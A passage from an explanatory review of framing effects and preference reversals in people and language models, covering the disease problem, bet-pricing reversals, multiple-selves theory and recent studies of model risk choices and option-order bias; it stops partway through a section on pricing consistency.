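# Framing effects and preference reversals in language models: one inconsistent chooser or several selves?

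## What do framing effects and multiple selves mean?

A framing effect is a change in someone's choice caused by a change in the frame, the wording that describes the options, while the outcomes stay the same. Psychologists have documented framing effects in people for decades, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show similar shifts. A model may choose differently when the wording changes, and it may also change its answer when the options swap places or when the question is part of a larger task. One explanation, borrowed from economics and psychology, is that a single chooser may contain several selves. A self here is a set of preferences that stays the same across tasks whenever it is active. Most of the rival explanations also began as attempts to explain people.

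### The disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect is a question about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Under Program B, there is a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will. In this group, 72% chose Program A, the certain option.

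A second group of 155 read the same story with different programs. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Under Program D, the chance of no deaths is one in three, and the chance that all 600 people die is two in three. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, Program C, while 78% chose the gamble, Program D.

But if 200 of 600 people live, then 400 die, so A and C are the same program, and B and D are the same program. Either choice is reasonable on its own, since a person can prefer a certain result or take a chance on saving everyone. The problem is that the preference changed with the words "saved" and "die". Different students answered the two versions, so no individual student gave contradictory answers. Still, if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched from the sure program to the gamble when the wording changed (72% − 22% = 50%).

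Expertise does not seem to offer much protection. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Their later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), describes a study in which people compared surgery with radiation for lung cancer. Some saw the statistics as survival rates and others saw them as death rates. With the survival wording, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with more than 40% with the mortality wording, probably because "none die during treatment" sounds like a bigger advantage than "all live through it". The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

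### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Someone may also prefer A to B when asked one way and B to A when asked another, even if the description of the options stays the same. This is called a preference reversal. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) provides the classic case, using pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

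In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Most of them, 127 of the 173, put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one, though you would expect people to ask more for the bet they would rather play. The reverse was rare, and 144 students never priced the safer bet higher after choosing the riskier one.

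The students' own ratings suggest that they cared which bet they got. On a scale from 1 for a slight preference to 4 for a very strong one, their ratings averaged 2.94, and were as high when they reversed their preference as when they were consistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random slips could produce the whole pattern. Their model assumed that the true preference is for the safer bet with probability *p*, and that people sometimes report the wrong answer, at one error rate when they choose and another when they set prices. Under this model, the frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers determine *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25. The estimates from the three experiments were 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The model comes closest to these at *p* = 0.5, where the two kinds of mismatch between choice and price should be equally common. In the first experiment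 they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers. So people did sometimes slip, but slips around one true preference cannot explain the whole pattern.

Their own explanation is that the two tasks lead people to handle the information differently. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the bet with the $16 prize. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. In this explanation, one person uses two procedures, and a few of the students gave much the same account when the experimenters interviewed them.

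The reversal can also cost money. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real winnings on a roulette wheel, after three rounds of choices and prices and much coaching. Eleven still reversed at least some of the time. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, reversed every time. He chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, yet he priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that one back for 400. The trader would then hold both bets again, plus 150 of the student's points, and could repeat the cycle. Economists call this a money pump. Of the eleven students the experimenters interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three changed only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused and insisted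 that their answers reflected how they felt.

### What the two results break

Each result violates a principle that most theories of rational choice take for granted. Responses to the disease problem violate description invariance, the principle that describing the same outcomes differently should not change which option is preferred. According to Tversky and Kahneman, this principle is so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Responses to the bets violate procedure invariance, the principle that the method of asking should not change the preference either.

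Procedure invariance fails outside gambling too. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) describe a study about a polluted beach. One program cleans it completely for $750,000 a year, and another cleans it partly for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programs, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally good, and their figures implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases.

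Cailloux and Destercke count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it holds steady over a reasonable stretch of time and through irrelevant changes of context. By that standard, a person whose choice flips with the wording has no preference between the two options, rather than two conflicting ones. This conclusion depends heavily on the definition, and they grant that a researcher can still obtain a complete ranking by narrowing the question, for instance by studying choices and ignoring prices.

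### Scores and noisy choices

A utility function is the usual way to write down a consistent set of preferences. It gives each option a score, *u*, and the chooser prefers A to B if *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B).

It helps to see why this runs into trouble with the disease problem. Write *u*(*n*) for the value of *n* survivors. When an option is risky, the standard theory weights each outcome's score by its probability, so the sure program scores *u*(200) and the gamble scores ⅓*u*(600) + ⅔*u*(0). A cautious person has a utility function that makes the first number larger, and a risk-taker has one that makes the second larger. Either is fine. But the "die" wording leads to exactly the same two expressions, because 400 deaths leave 200 survivors. No utility function over survivors, whatever its shape, favours the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other. (Tversky and Kahneman's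 alternative, prospect theory, gets around this by scoring gains and losses from a reference point.)

People also waver when nothing about the question changes. Someone who faces the same two options again and again will often pick one on some occasions and the other on the rest. A noisy version of the utility function accommodates this by making the chance of choosing A depend on the gap between the two scores. A common choice is the logistic formula:

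P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

If the scores are equal, the chooser takes each option half the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the chooser takes A 73% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the gap widens. Researchers often use the formula in reverse. They collect many pairwise choices (forced choices between two options) and look for the scores that best fit how often the chooser took each option.

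Noise in this sense makes the answer vary from one try to the next, but if the scores don't change, A should remain the more frequent choice under every wording. A confusing question might lower A's share from 73% towards 50%, but it could not lower it to 22%.

### Several selves in one person

Everything so far assumes that a person has at most one set of preferences and applies it well or badly. The multiple-selves idea drops that assumption, and economists have built formal models on it. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, gives an everyday example. A woman may think of herself mainly as a mother when she is with her children and mainly as a professional at work, and the two roles can carry quite different values. Her choices ought to reflect what she wants as a whole person rather than depend on which role is on her mind.

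Shafir describes an experiment, run with Robyn LeBoeuf, that tested this on undergraduates, who are both novice scholars and members of a busy social scene. Half of them first answered a short survey on topics such as co-ed dormitory bathrooms, meant to bring their social identity to mind. The other half answered a survey about political issues relevant to students, meant to evoke their scholarly identity. Everyone then made the same hypothetical choices between a serious item and a lighter one, such as *The Economist* or *Cosmopolitan*. The students who had taken the political survey chose the serious item significantly more often. The options, their descriptions and the method of asking were the same for both groups, so this is a different kind of shift from those in the disease problem and the bets.

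The participants in a second experiment were Chinese-Americans who were born in East Asia and had lived in the United States for almost 16 years on average. Half received all their materials in Chinese and named a Chinese landmark they had visited or would like to visit. The other half did the same in English with an American landmark. All then made four decisions, including whether to buy a car in an unusual colour and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate). Participants leaned further towards the stereotypically American options when their American identity had been brought to mind. However, the language of the materials changed along with the identity, so language alone may have caused part of the difference.

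LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010), in *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, reported the same pattern for both role-based and cultural identities. People's choices moved towards whichever identity was salient, and could conflict with what the same people would have chosen under another. The effect arose only in people who held the identity and identified with it. This counts against the simplest deflationary reading, in which the opening questions just suggest an answer to everyone. The questions seem to have drawn on something that some participants already had and others lacked. People were also less satisfied with a choice if a different identity was salient when they later evaluated or used what they had chosen.

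This shows that a cue can move choices in the direction of an identity, but it is weak evidence that people have several selves. A self in the strict sense has to bring the same preferences to one task after another, and these choices were all made straight after a survey. They could also come from a single person who cares about both study and fun and whose attention shifts between them. It is also hard to separate a frame from an identity cue. Shafir cites an experiment in which people cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma-type game when it was named "Wall Street" than when it was named "community". He suggests that the first name calls up a competitive identity, but the result could equally be described as a framing effect.

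### How a language model produces a choice

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people. That text includes arguments, advice columns, novels and, very likely, many discussions of the disease problem itself, so the model learns to continue text in the manner of many different people. Developers then train it further, for example on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, so that it responds as a helpful assistant. When a user asks it to choose between A and B, the model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the whole prompt, including the wording, the order of the options and any surrounding task. Software usually then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can produce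 A on one run and B on the next. Many recent models also write out their reasoning first, and the final choice depends on that reasoning too. This procedure doesn't require a stored ranking of the options, though training may have produced something that works like one.

There are four main explanations for why a model's choices shift. The noise explanation is that they vary at random around one fixed ranking. The single-chooser explanation is that the shifts come from one set of preferences, or one rule of evaluation, responding to the context. A third explanation is that the model has no settled preference until it is asked, and the way of asking helps create the answer. The multiple-selves explanation is that different contexts call up different selves, each with its own preferences. The model would then be a composite agent, a chooser whose behaviour makes most sense as the work of two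 or more selves.

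## How far does gain or loss wording change a model's attitude to risk?

Models that answer without writing out any reasoning can react to gain and loss wording as strongly as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, and sometimes more strongly. Models that reason first are usually less affected, though there are exceptions. Most of the direct evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced.

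### The disease problem in four settings

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each puts 600 people, 600 units of equipment, 600 hectares or $600,000 at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the chance of saving everything is 1 in 3, so both options have the same average result. In the other two scenarios, that chance is between 10% and 50%.

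Every scenario also had a mirrored version, with the same facts in the opposite wording. "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain". Without the mirrored versions, the outbreak and the fund would always have appeared as gains and the storm and the wildfire as losses, so nobody could have told whether a model was reacting to the wording or the topic.

The six models made 11,519 choices. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, or none. The table gives the percentage of safe choices under gain wording, then under loss wording. The gap in brackets is in percentage points and was calculated before rounding.

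| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 / 5 (79) | 99 / 55 (44) | 99 / 68 (32) |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 / 28 (69) | 98 / 97 (2) | 100 / 90 (10) |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 38 (62) | 100 / 89 (11) | 100 / 96 (4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 / 23 (60) | 96 / 60 (36) | 100 / 34 (66) |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 59 (41) | 99 / 84 (15) | 100 / 94 (6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 / 70 (27) | 98 / 81 (17) | 98 / 92 (7) |

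With no cards, every model gambled more under loss wording, which is the usual human pattern. In four of the six models, most choices switched from the safe option to the gamble. Noise around one fixed ranking cannot produce a shift that large.

The exact sentences also mattered. Chandramouli and Gernand ran two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. With no cards, a model's gap varied by 7 to 50 points between versions, depending on the model. So Llama 4 Maverick's figure of 79 points, for example, applies to one set of sentences, and other sentences would give a different figure.

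### Why reading more seemed to help

The cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. In every model the gap was smaller with two cards than with none, and in four models it shrank further with four cards. These results may suggest, but do not establish, that the wording stops affecting a well-informed model.

But the cards mostly favoured the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the safe program works immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects, while the gamble takes about two weeks to work and has unknown side effects at full scale. Only the benefits card gives a reason to gamble. The models also tended to pick the cards on reliability and the worst case, which restate how the gamble could fail.

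The models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so anything that makes the gamble look worse can noticeably raise the share of safe choices only under loss wording. The gap then closes even if the model is just as sensitive to wording as before. The gap may also have closed for other reasons. The benefits card describes what each option keeps and the worst-case card describes what it loses, so a model that opened both had seen both frames. Models with cards also answered in two steps, while models without cards answered in one.

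GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit these patterns neatly. Under loss wording, its share of safe choices rose from 23% with no cards to 60% with two, then fell to 34% with four, even though the prompt then contained more reasons to avoid the gamble.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios and the same cards to 198 university students. Students who had opened at most one card made the safe choice 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% of the time in the loss scenarios. The gain-minus-loss difference was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four.

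That looks like the pattern in the models, but it can't show that reading the cards made people less sensitive to wording. The students decided how many cards to open, so the ones who read more may have been more careful from the start. They also saw the gain scenarios first and never saw the mirrored versions, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of topic, order and tiredness. They opened at most one card in 28% of the gain decisions and in 54% of the loss decisions, which came later. For the same reasons, the difference between the students' 19 points and the models' 27 to 79 doesn't show that people are less easily swayed.

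### Reasoning models and conversational models

Chandramouli and Gernand asked all six models to answer directly, and they switched off Gemini's thinking step. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, included models that work through a problem before answering. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of bets, once as winnings and once as losses:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
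- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. For the leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlations were below 0.5. The conversational models also changed their choices depending on the order of the options, whether the choice was about winning or losing, and whether they were asked for an explanation, while the reasoning models mostly didn't. Neither group chose much like the people, whose choices correlated at no more than 0.42 with those of any leading model.

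Surprisingly, people also came out as less sensitive to gains and losses than the conversational models. This finding depends on how Ge and colleagues measure consistency. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so switching between them is not a change of frame in the strict sense. They count a chooser as consistent if its choice flips when the winnings become losses:

consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

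Here P(gain) is how often the chooser takes a given bet for gains, and P(loss) is how often the chooser takes the same bet for losses. In the second pair, someone who takes the certain 3,500 for gains and gambles for losses gets a perfect score of 1, but this is the classic human pattern that also appears in the disease problem. Someone who dislikes risk and takes the certain option both times gets 0, even though one ordinary utility function describes that person's choices.

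The human score is also calculated from everyone's pooled choices. If half the group picks each bet in both versions, the score is again 1, whether or not individuals switch between versions. In the statistical model that Ge and colleagues fitted, people's choices between losses were close to an even split. The result is therefore good evidence that conversational models do not behave like payoff maximisers, but rather poor evidence that people are unaffected by wording.

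### Past outcomes, explanations and mathematics

In another part of the experiment, Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each bet. The leading conversational models then chose the bet with the higher average payoff much less often, and their choices became more like people's. The leading reasoning models changed much less, although smaller reasoning models with publicly available weights also shifted sharply. People, by contrast, became somewhat better at picking the bet with the higher average.

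Some of this shift may be sensible. A bet with a 10% chance of paying out will show no payout in about 12% of 20-item lists (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), and 20 results are too few to tell a 33% chance from a 34% chance. Many models came closer to the payoff maximiser with 100 past results than with 20, as you'd expect if the short lists caused part of the shift.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models towards the higher average payoff. Asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse with either request. Ge and colleagues didn't control whether a model explained itself before or after it chose, so it is unclear how far the explanation shaped the choice and how far it only justified it afterwards.

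Ge and colleagues compared related models and suggest that training in mathematical reasoning determines which group a model falls into. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B landed in the conversational group and its mathematical version in the reasoning group. Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 showed the same split between their ordinary and "thinking" versions. Olmo's developers also published versions from intermediate stages of training. In these, the difference was already present after the first stage of fine-tuning, when a model learns from example responses, and later stages had no systematic effect. The developers had started the conversational version of the 7B Olmo model from an early reasoning version, so the extra training seems to have undone the effect.

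The link is plausible, but these pairs differ in more than mathematics. A model that has learned to write out its working will also calculate the average payoff more often, so it may have picked up a habit of calculating without changing its attitude to risk.

### When calculating doesn't settle the choice

Payne (2025) found in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* that gain or loss wording affected reasoning models too. The experiment used GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking step. Each scenario offered a guaranteed 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all of which average 0.5 points. The scenarios ranged from a business merger to a border dispute.

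The effect of loss wording depended heavily on the scenario. When the models played a coach in a championship game, they took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time in the loss version and 0.8% of the time in the gain version. In the border dispute, they sent in troops 75% of the time in the loss version and 32% in the gain version, and otherwise negotiated. Wording made almost no difference in the merger. In the career scenario, loss wording made them more cautious, and they chose the safest option 87.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% in the gain version. Models with a thinking step were no more consistent than the others.

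However, the two versions of a story often differ in their facts. The championship game is tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach that far behind should gamble, because protecting a losing score achieves nothing. The loss version of the career scenario mentions widespread layoffs, which are a decent reason to take the guaranteed job. These results show that models respond to the whole situation, and it's hard to say how much of the response comes from wording alone.

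Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same decisions in mathematical notation. In almost every run, both models answered that the options were equally good. When they had to pick one, they always took the certain option, whether the problem involved making a gain or preventing a loss. Payne concludes that the framing effect comes from the language. That may be right, but the notation also left out details such as the 15-point deficit and the layoffs, which could have contributed to the effect.

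Payne's findings on reasoning models probably differ from those of Ge and colleagues because the choices they tested were different. In Ge and colleagues' bets, one option always has the higher average payoff, so a model can choose by calculation alone. In Payne's scenarios, the options have equal averages. o3 calculated these correctly in about 85% of the military cases but still had to choose on other grounds that came from the story, such as deterrence or the danger of escalation.

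High-stakes advice is similar because often no calculation settles the matter. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about 240 situations in healthcare, finance, careers and education, and legal and consumer rights. They stated the same probability as either a chance of success or a chance of failure, and asked whether the model recommended an action, with "yes", "no" or "uncertain" as the possible answers. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steady reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' experiment, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of cases, and GPT-5 in 33.4%.

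Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a smaller test with three of the models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings. The best remedy was to state both probabilities every time, which cut the changes in answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities cut them only to 22.8%. So the changes seem to depend a good deal on which probability the prompt states.

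Loss wording also doesn't consistently make models more reckless or more cautious. It made the models in the disease problem gamble more, but it made the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment warn against the risky step. In the disease problem both options involve deaths, whereas in the advice cases the wording mentions failure only for the action being considered.

A strong human-like dislike of losses isn't a likely cause either. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated that models weigh a loss 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as an equal gain, compared with about 2.25 times for people. Most of the models also took the certain option when the average payoffs were equal, as GPT-4o and o3 did in Payne's notation.

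The study with the most models used a vote rather than a gamble. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine that every living person must choose A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die if too few others choose it. One prompt began by saying that anyone who chooses A is guaranteed to survive. The other described what happens to everyone when most people choose A or most choose B. The share of B answers rose from 4.3% with the first prompt to 68.8% with the second.

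That is a large shift, but a model could change its answer without changing its attitude to risk, because the safety of choosing B depends on what other people do. If the second prompt makes B look like the cooperative choice, more people will presumably pick it, which makes it safer. Answers that came with a reasoning step shifted less, from 0.3% to 25.4%, compared with 5.4% to 81.1% for the others. The two groups probably contain a different mix of models, so Wang and Zhang's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

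### Do models remember the famous problems?

The disease problem has been in textbooks for decades, so a model may answer it from memory. That could exaggerate the framing effect if the model repeats the well-known human answers, or hide it if the model recognises the test and treats both versions alike.

Chandramouli and Gernand's results offer some weak evidence of this. With cards open, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o made the safe choice at least 96% of the time in seven of the eight scenario versions. In the eighth, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain", they made it 73% and 66% of the time. This version closely resembles one half of the original disease problem. It is also the only one that mentions deaths, so the word "die" may be responsible. The new topics offer limited protection anyway, because the storm and the wildfire keep the original's 600 units at risk and its certain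 loss of 400.

Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in classic bets, so the models could not have recalled the problems word for word, though they could still have recognised the type of problem. Payne wrote new stories and added a third option. Payne argues that if the models had memorised "gamble when you are losing", they would have gambled when losing in every story, but the career scenario showed the opposite pattern. This is a good argument against one memorised rule, but the models could still have learned a different habit for each kind of story, which is roughly what Payne believes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 draft new situations and screened them by hand, while Wang and Zhang used one fixed pair of prompts.

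The most direct check is to edit the famous problem and see whether the effect persists. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports this test on a decision model called Jev, which chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs of the edited version. Loss wording still changed the probabilities behind those choices, but it made the gamble about 11 percentage points less likely, the opposite of its effect in the original problem. Jev's human-like pattern may therefore have depended on the familiar text. The same comparison on many more models would be useful.

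### Models released since mid-2026

Chandramouli and Gernand tested models from 2024 and 2025, as did Payne. The newest models Ge and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the newest Zhang and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of these models are at least one generation behind the current ones.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount between 5 and 15, and the researchers looked for the amount at which each model switched. They tried 37 rewordings and 31 versions with an extra sentence that shouldn't matter, and they also varied the order and format of the question. For the first three models, the switching point moved by less than 0.2 tokens. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by between 0.4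 and 1.5 tokens. (The figures for rewordings and extra sentences leave out the fifth of the versions that varied most.)

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Results from older OpenAI models support this idea, since those models came closer to the average payoff when they saw all the amounts together or explained their thinking, both of which make the calculation easier.

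The answers were less steady in realistic stories. Small changes to the prompt barely moved them when a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing. The same kind of change moved them several times as much when a bad outcome only meant less revenue or fewer trips and the prompt left open whether to maximise the number or be careful. This fits the explanation for Payne's results, where the calculation also left the choice open.

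The new models don't always choose by average payoff, either. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would accept a guaranteed amount about 8% below the average.

The token gamble can only end in a gain or nothing, so it doesn't show how these four models would answer the disease problem. Mikaelson and colleagues expect language models to show framing effects like those in people, and they call for a fuller test.

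## Do option order and the way of asking reverse a model's choices?

Option order can reverse a model's choice when the model has only a weak preference between the options. Researchers can measure this effect and remove most of it, but reversals caused by how the question is asked are harder to remove. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, as the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments did. Reasoning reduced this pattern but did not eliminate it.

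### Separating a preference from a position effect

A position effect is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shopping agents picked the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and about 65% of the time when the other cues were weak. Smaller models seem more prone to position effects, according to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026). The usual precaution is counterbalancing, which means asking about every pair of options in both orders.

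Suppose a model picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. It seems to prefer A in one order and B in the other, but a single preference combined with a position pull can produce both figures. Running the logistic formula backwards turns a probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where the preference and the pull simply add up:

A first: ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 = preference + pull

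A second: ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 = preference − pull

Half the sum of the two figures is the preference for A, about 0.90, and half the difference is the position pull, about 1.30. Without the pull, the model would choose A 71% of the time. The pull is stronger than the preference, so the model usually chooses whichever option comes first. A reversal like this is not evidence for several selves, because one preference and one pull explain it completely.

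The same pull matters more when the options are close. A pull of 0.5 moves A's share from 62% to 38% if the model has no preference, but only from 97% to 92% if the preference for A is 3. This would explain why the shopping agents relied more on position when the other cues were weak. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly attributes much of the inconsistency in models that judge text quality to close pairs.

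Order effects are so common that even small ones are worth checking for. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested models in fixed configurations. Order made a significant difference in all 18 configurations that gave enough usable answers to measure its effect. Ten favoured the first position and eight favoured the second, by up to 16 percentage points.

The first option usually also carries the letter A, so a model that favors it may be responding to the letter rather than the position. Researchers can separate the two by moving the letters without moving the options. *GYROval* (2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which the letter mattered more. But *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) suggests that position matters more in long lists. When models chose from up to 160 numbered candidates, their picks clustered near the start of the list even with the numbering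 reversed. Both findings could be right, since choosing between two lettered options is a different task from searching through 160.

### When an average of 50% hides a fixed answer

Averaging over both option orders can hide a model's preference for a position. A model that always answers "B" picks a given option 0% of the time in one order and 100% in the other, which averages to 50%, the same as for an indifferent model.

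In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas and collected 20 answers to each dilemma in each option order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders, so across the two orders it chose each side exactly 50% of the time. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same side 93% of the time.

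Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter is the same in both orders. Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription command-line tool, 39% through the developer's direct interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance, so the figures with reasoning are no longer a sign that the models stick to one letter.

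A strong pull toward the first option can hide a real preference. If the preference stays at 0.90 in log-odds, as before, but the pull rises to 8, the model picks A more than 99.9% of the time when A comes first and about 0.1% of the time when it comes second. The average is 50%, and 20 answers in each order would almost certainly show no sign of the preference. So a result near 50% means little unless the researchers also report the two orders separately.

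### Choosing and pricing bets

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a version of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. This version used 28 pairs of bets, each made up of a safer bet and a riskier one with a larger prize. In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal average payoffs, and in others one bet had a modestly higher average payoff.

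In separate calls with no shared context, each model chose between the two bets, named a selling price for the safer one and named a selling price for the riskier one. The author repeated every question ten times in each of three prompt formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. Including eight extra pairs in which one bet was plainly better, the total was 25,920 calls. The order of the bets was exactly balanced.

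Since the calls were separate, no single answer contradicts another, and the rate of reversals has to come from the overall shares. Let *c* be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and *d* the share of price comparisons in which the riskier bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. Then:

classic reversals = *c* × *d*

opposite reversals = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*)

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices the riskier one higher 65% of the time, classic reversals make up 52% of cases and opposite reversals 7%. The table gives the averages for the main prompt format.

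| Reasoning setting | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% |
| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% |

These reversals don't look random, although their total rate of 48.4% is close to the 50% that random answers would produce. Random answers would split evenly between the two kinds of reversal, but about four in five of these go in the classic direction.

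The same reasoning rules out equal random errors around one true ranking. Suppose each method gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and the model truly prefers the safer bet. A classic reversal then needs a correct choice and a pricing error, which has probability (1 − *e*) × *e*. The opposite reversal needs a wrong choice and correct pricing, which has the same probability, *e* × (1 − *e*). If the model truly prefers the riskier bet, the two expressions swap and are still equal. An error rate of 20% gives 16% of each kind, and no error rate gives 38.9% of one and 9.5% of the other.

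Unequal errors are harder to rule out as an explanation. If pricing is noisier than choosing, reversals will run mostly in the classic direction for bets where the model truly prefers the safer option. But *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its basic assumptions about noise, a chooser with stable preferences must favour the same bet more than half the time with both methods. Such a chooser could not choose the safer bet 80% of the time and price it higher only 35% of the time, as in the example above. Averages over 28 pairs can't show how many pairs break this rule, so unequal noise may explain part of the result.

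O'Donoghue and colleagues applied the rule to 323 earlier human experiments and could statistically rule out stable preferences in only about 20% of them, even under their strongest assumptions. The share is low partly because those experiments pool people with different tastes. A model can answer the same question many times, so researchers could check each pair separately.

The models in the LessWrong experiment rarely contradicted themselves when one bet was plainly better, so their other contradictions don't come from an inability to compare bets. Pairing up separate calls didn't create the contradictions either. Given how often the models chose each answer, at least 34.2% of cases must contain a contradiction at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest, however the answers are paired. More reasoning reduced contradictions in all four models, most in Claude and least in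 GPT-5.5.

The models may anchor on the prize when they set a price, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people do, or they may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) offer another explanation for the reversal in people, one that doesn't require their preferences to change. A long shot is hard to compare with a sure sum of money, so people price it closer to the middle of the range on offer, which is usually too high. In their experiments, the overall reversal disappeared when people valued bets by naming a probability of winning instead of a price. The same change would be a good test for models.

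### Prices, ratings and free answers

Inconsistencies between ways of asking also appear outside gambling. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked about flights, hotels and apartments. One question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to like two offers equally. If someone would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost the same, the second has to become $100 cheaper to be equally good.

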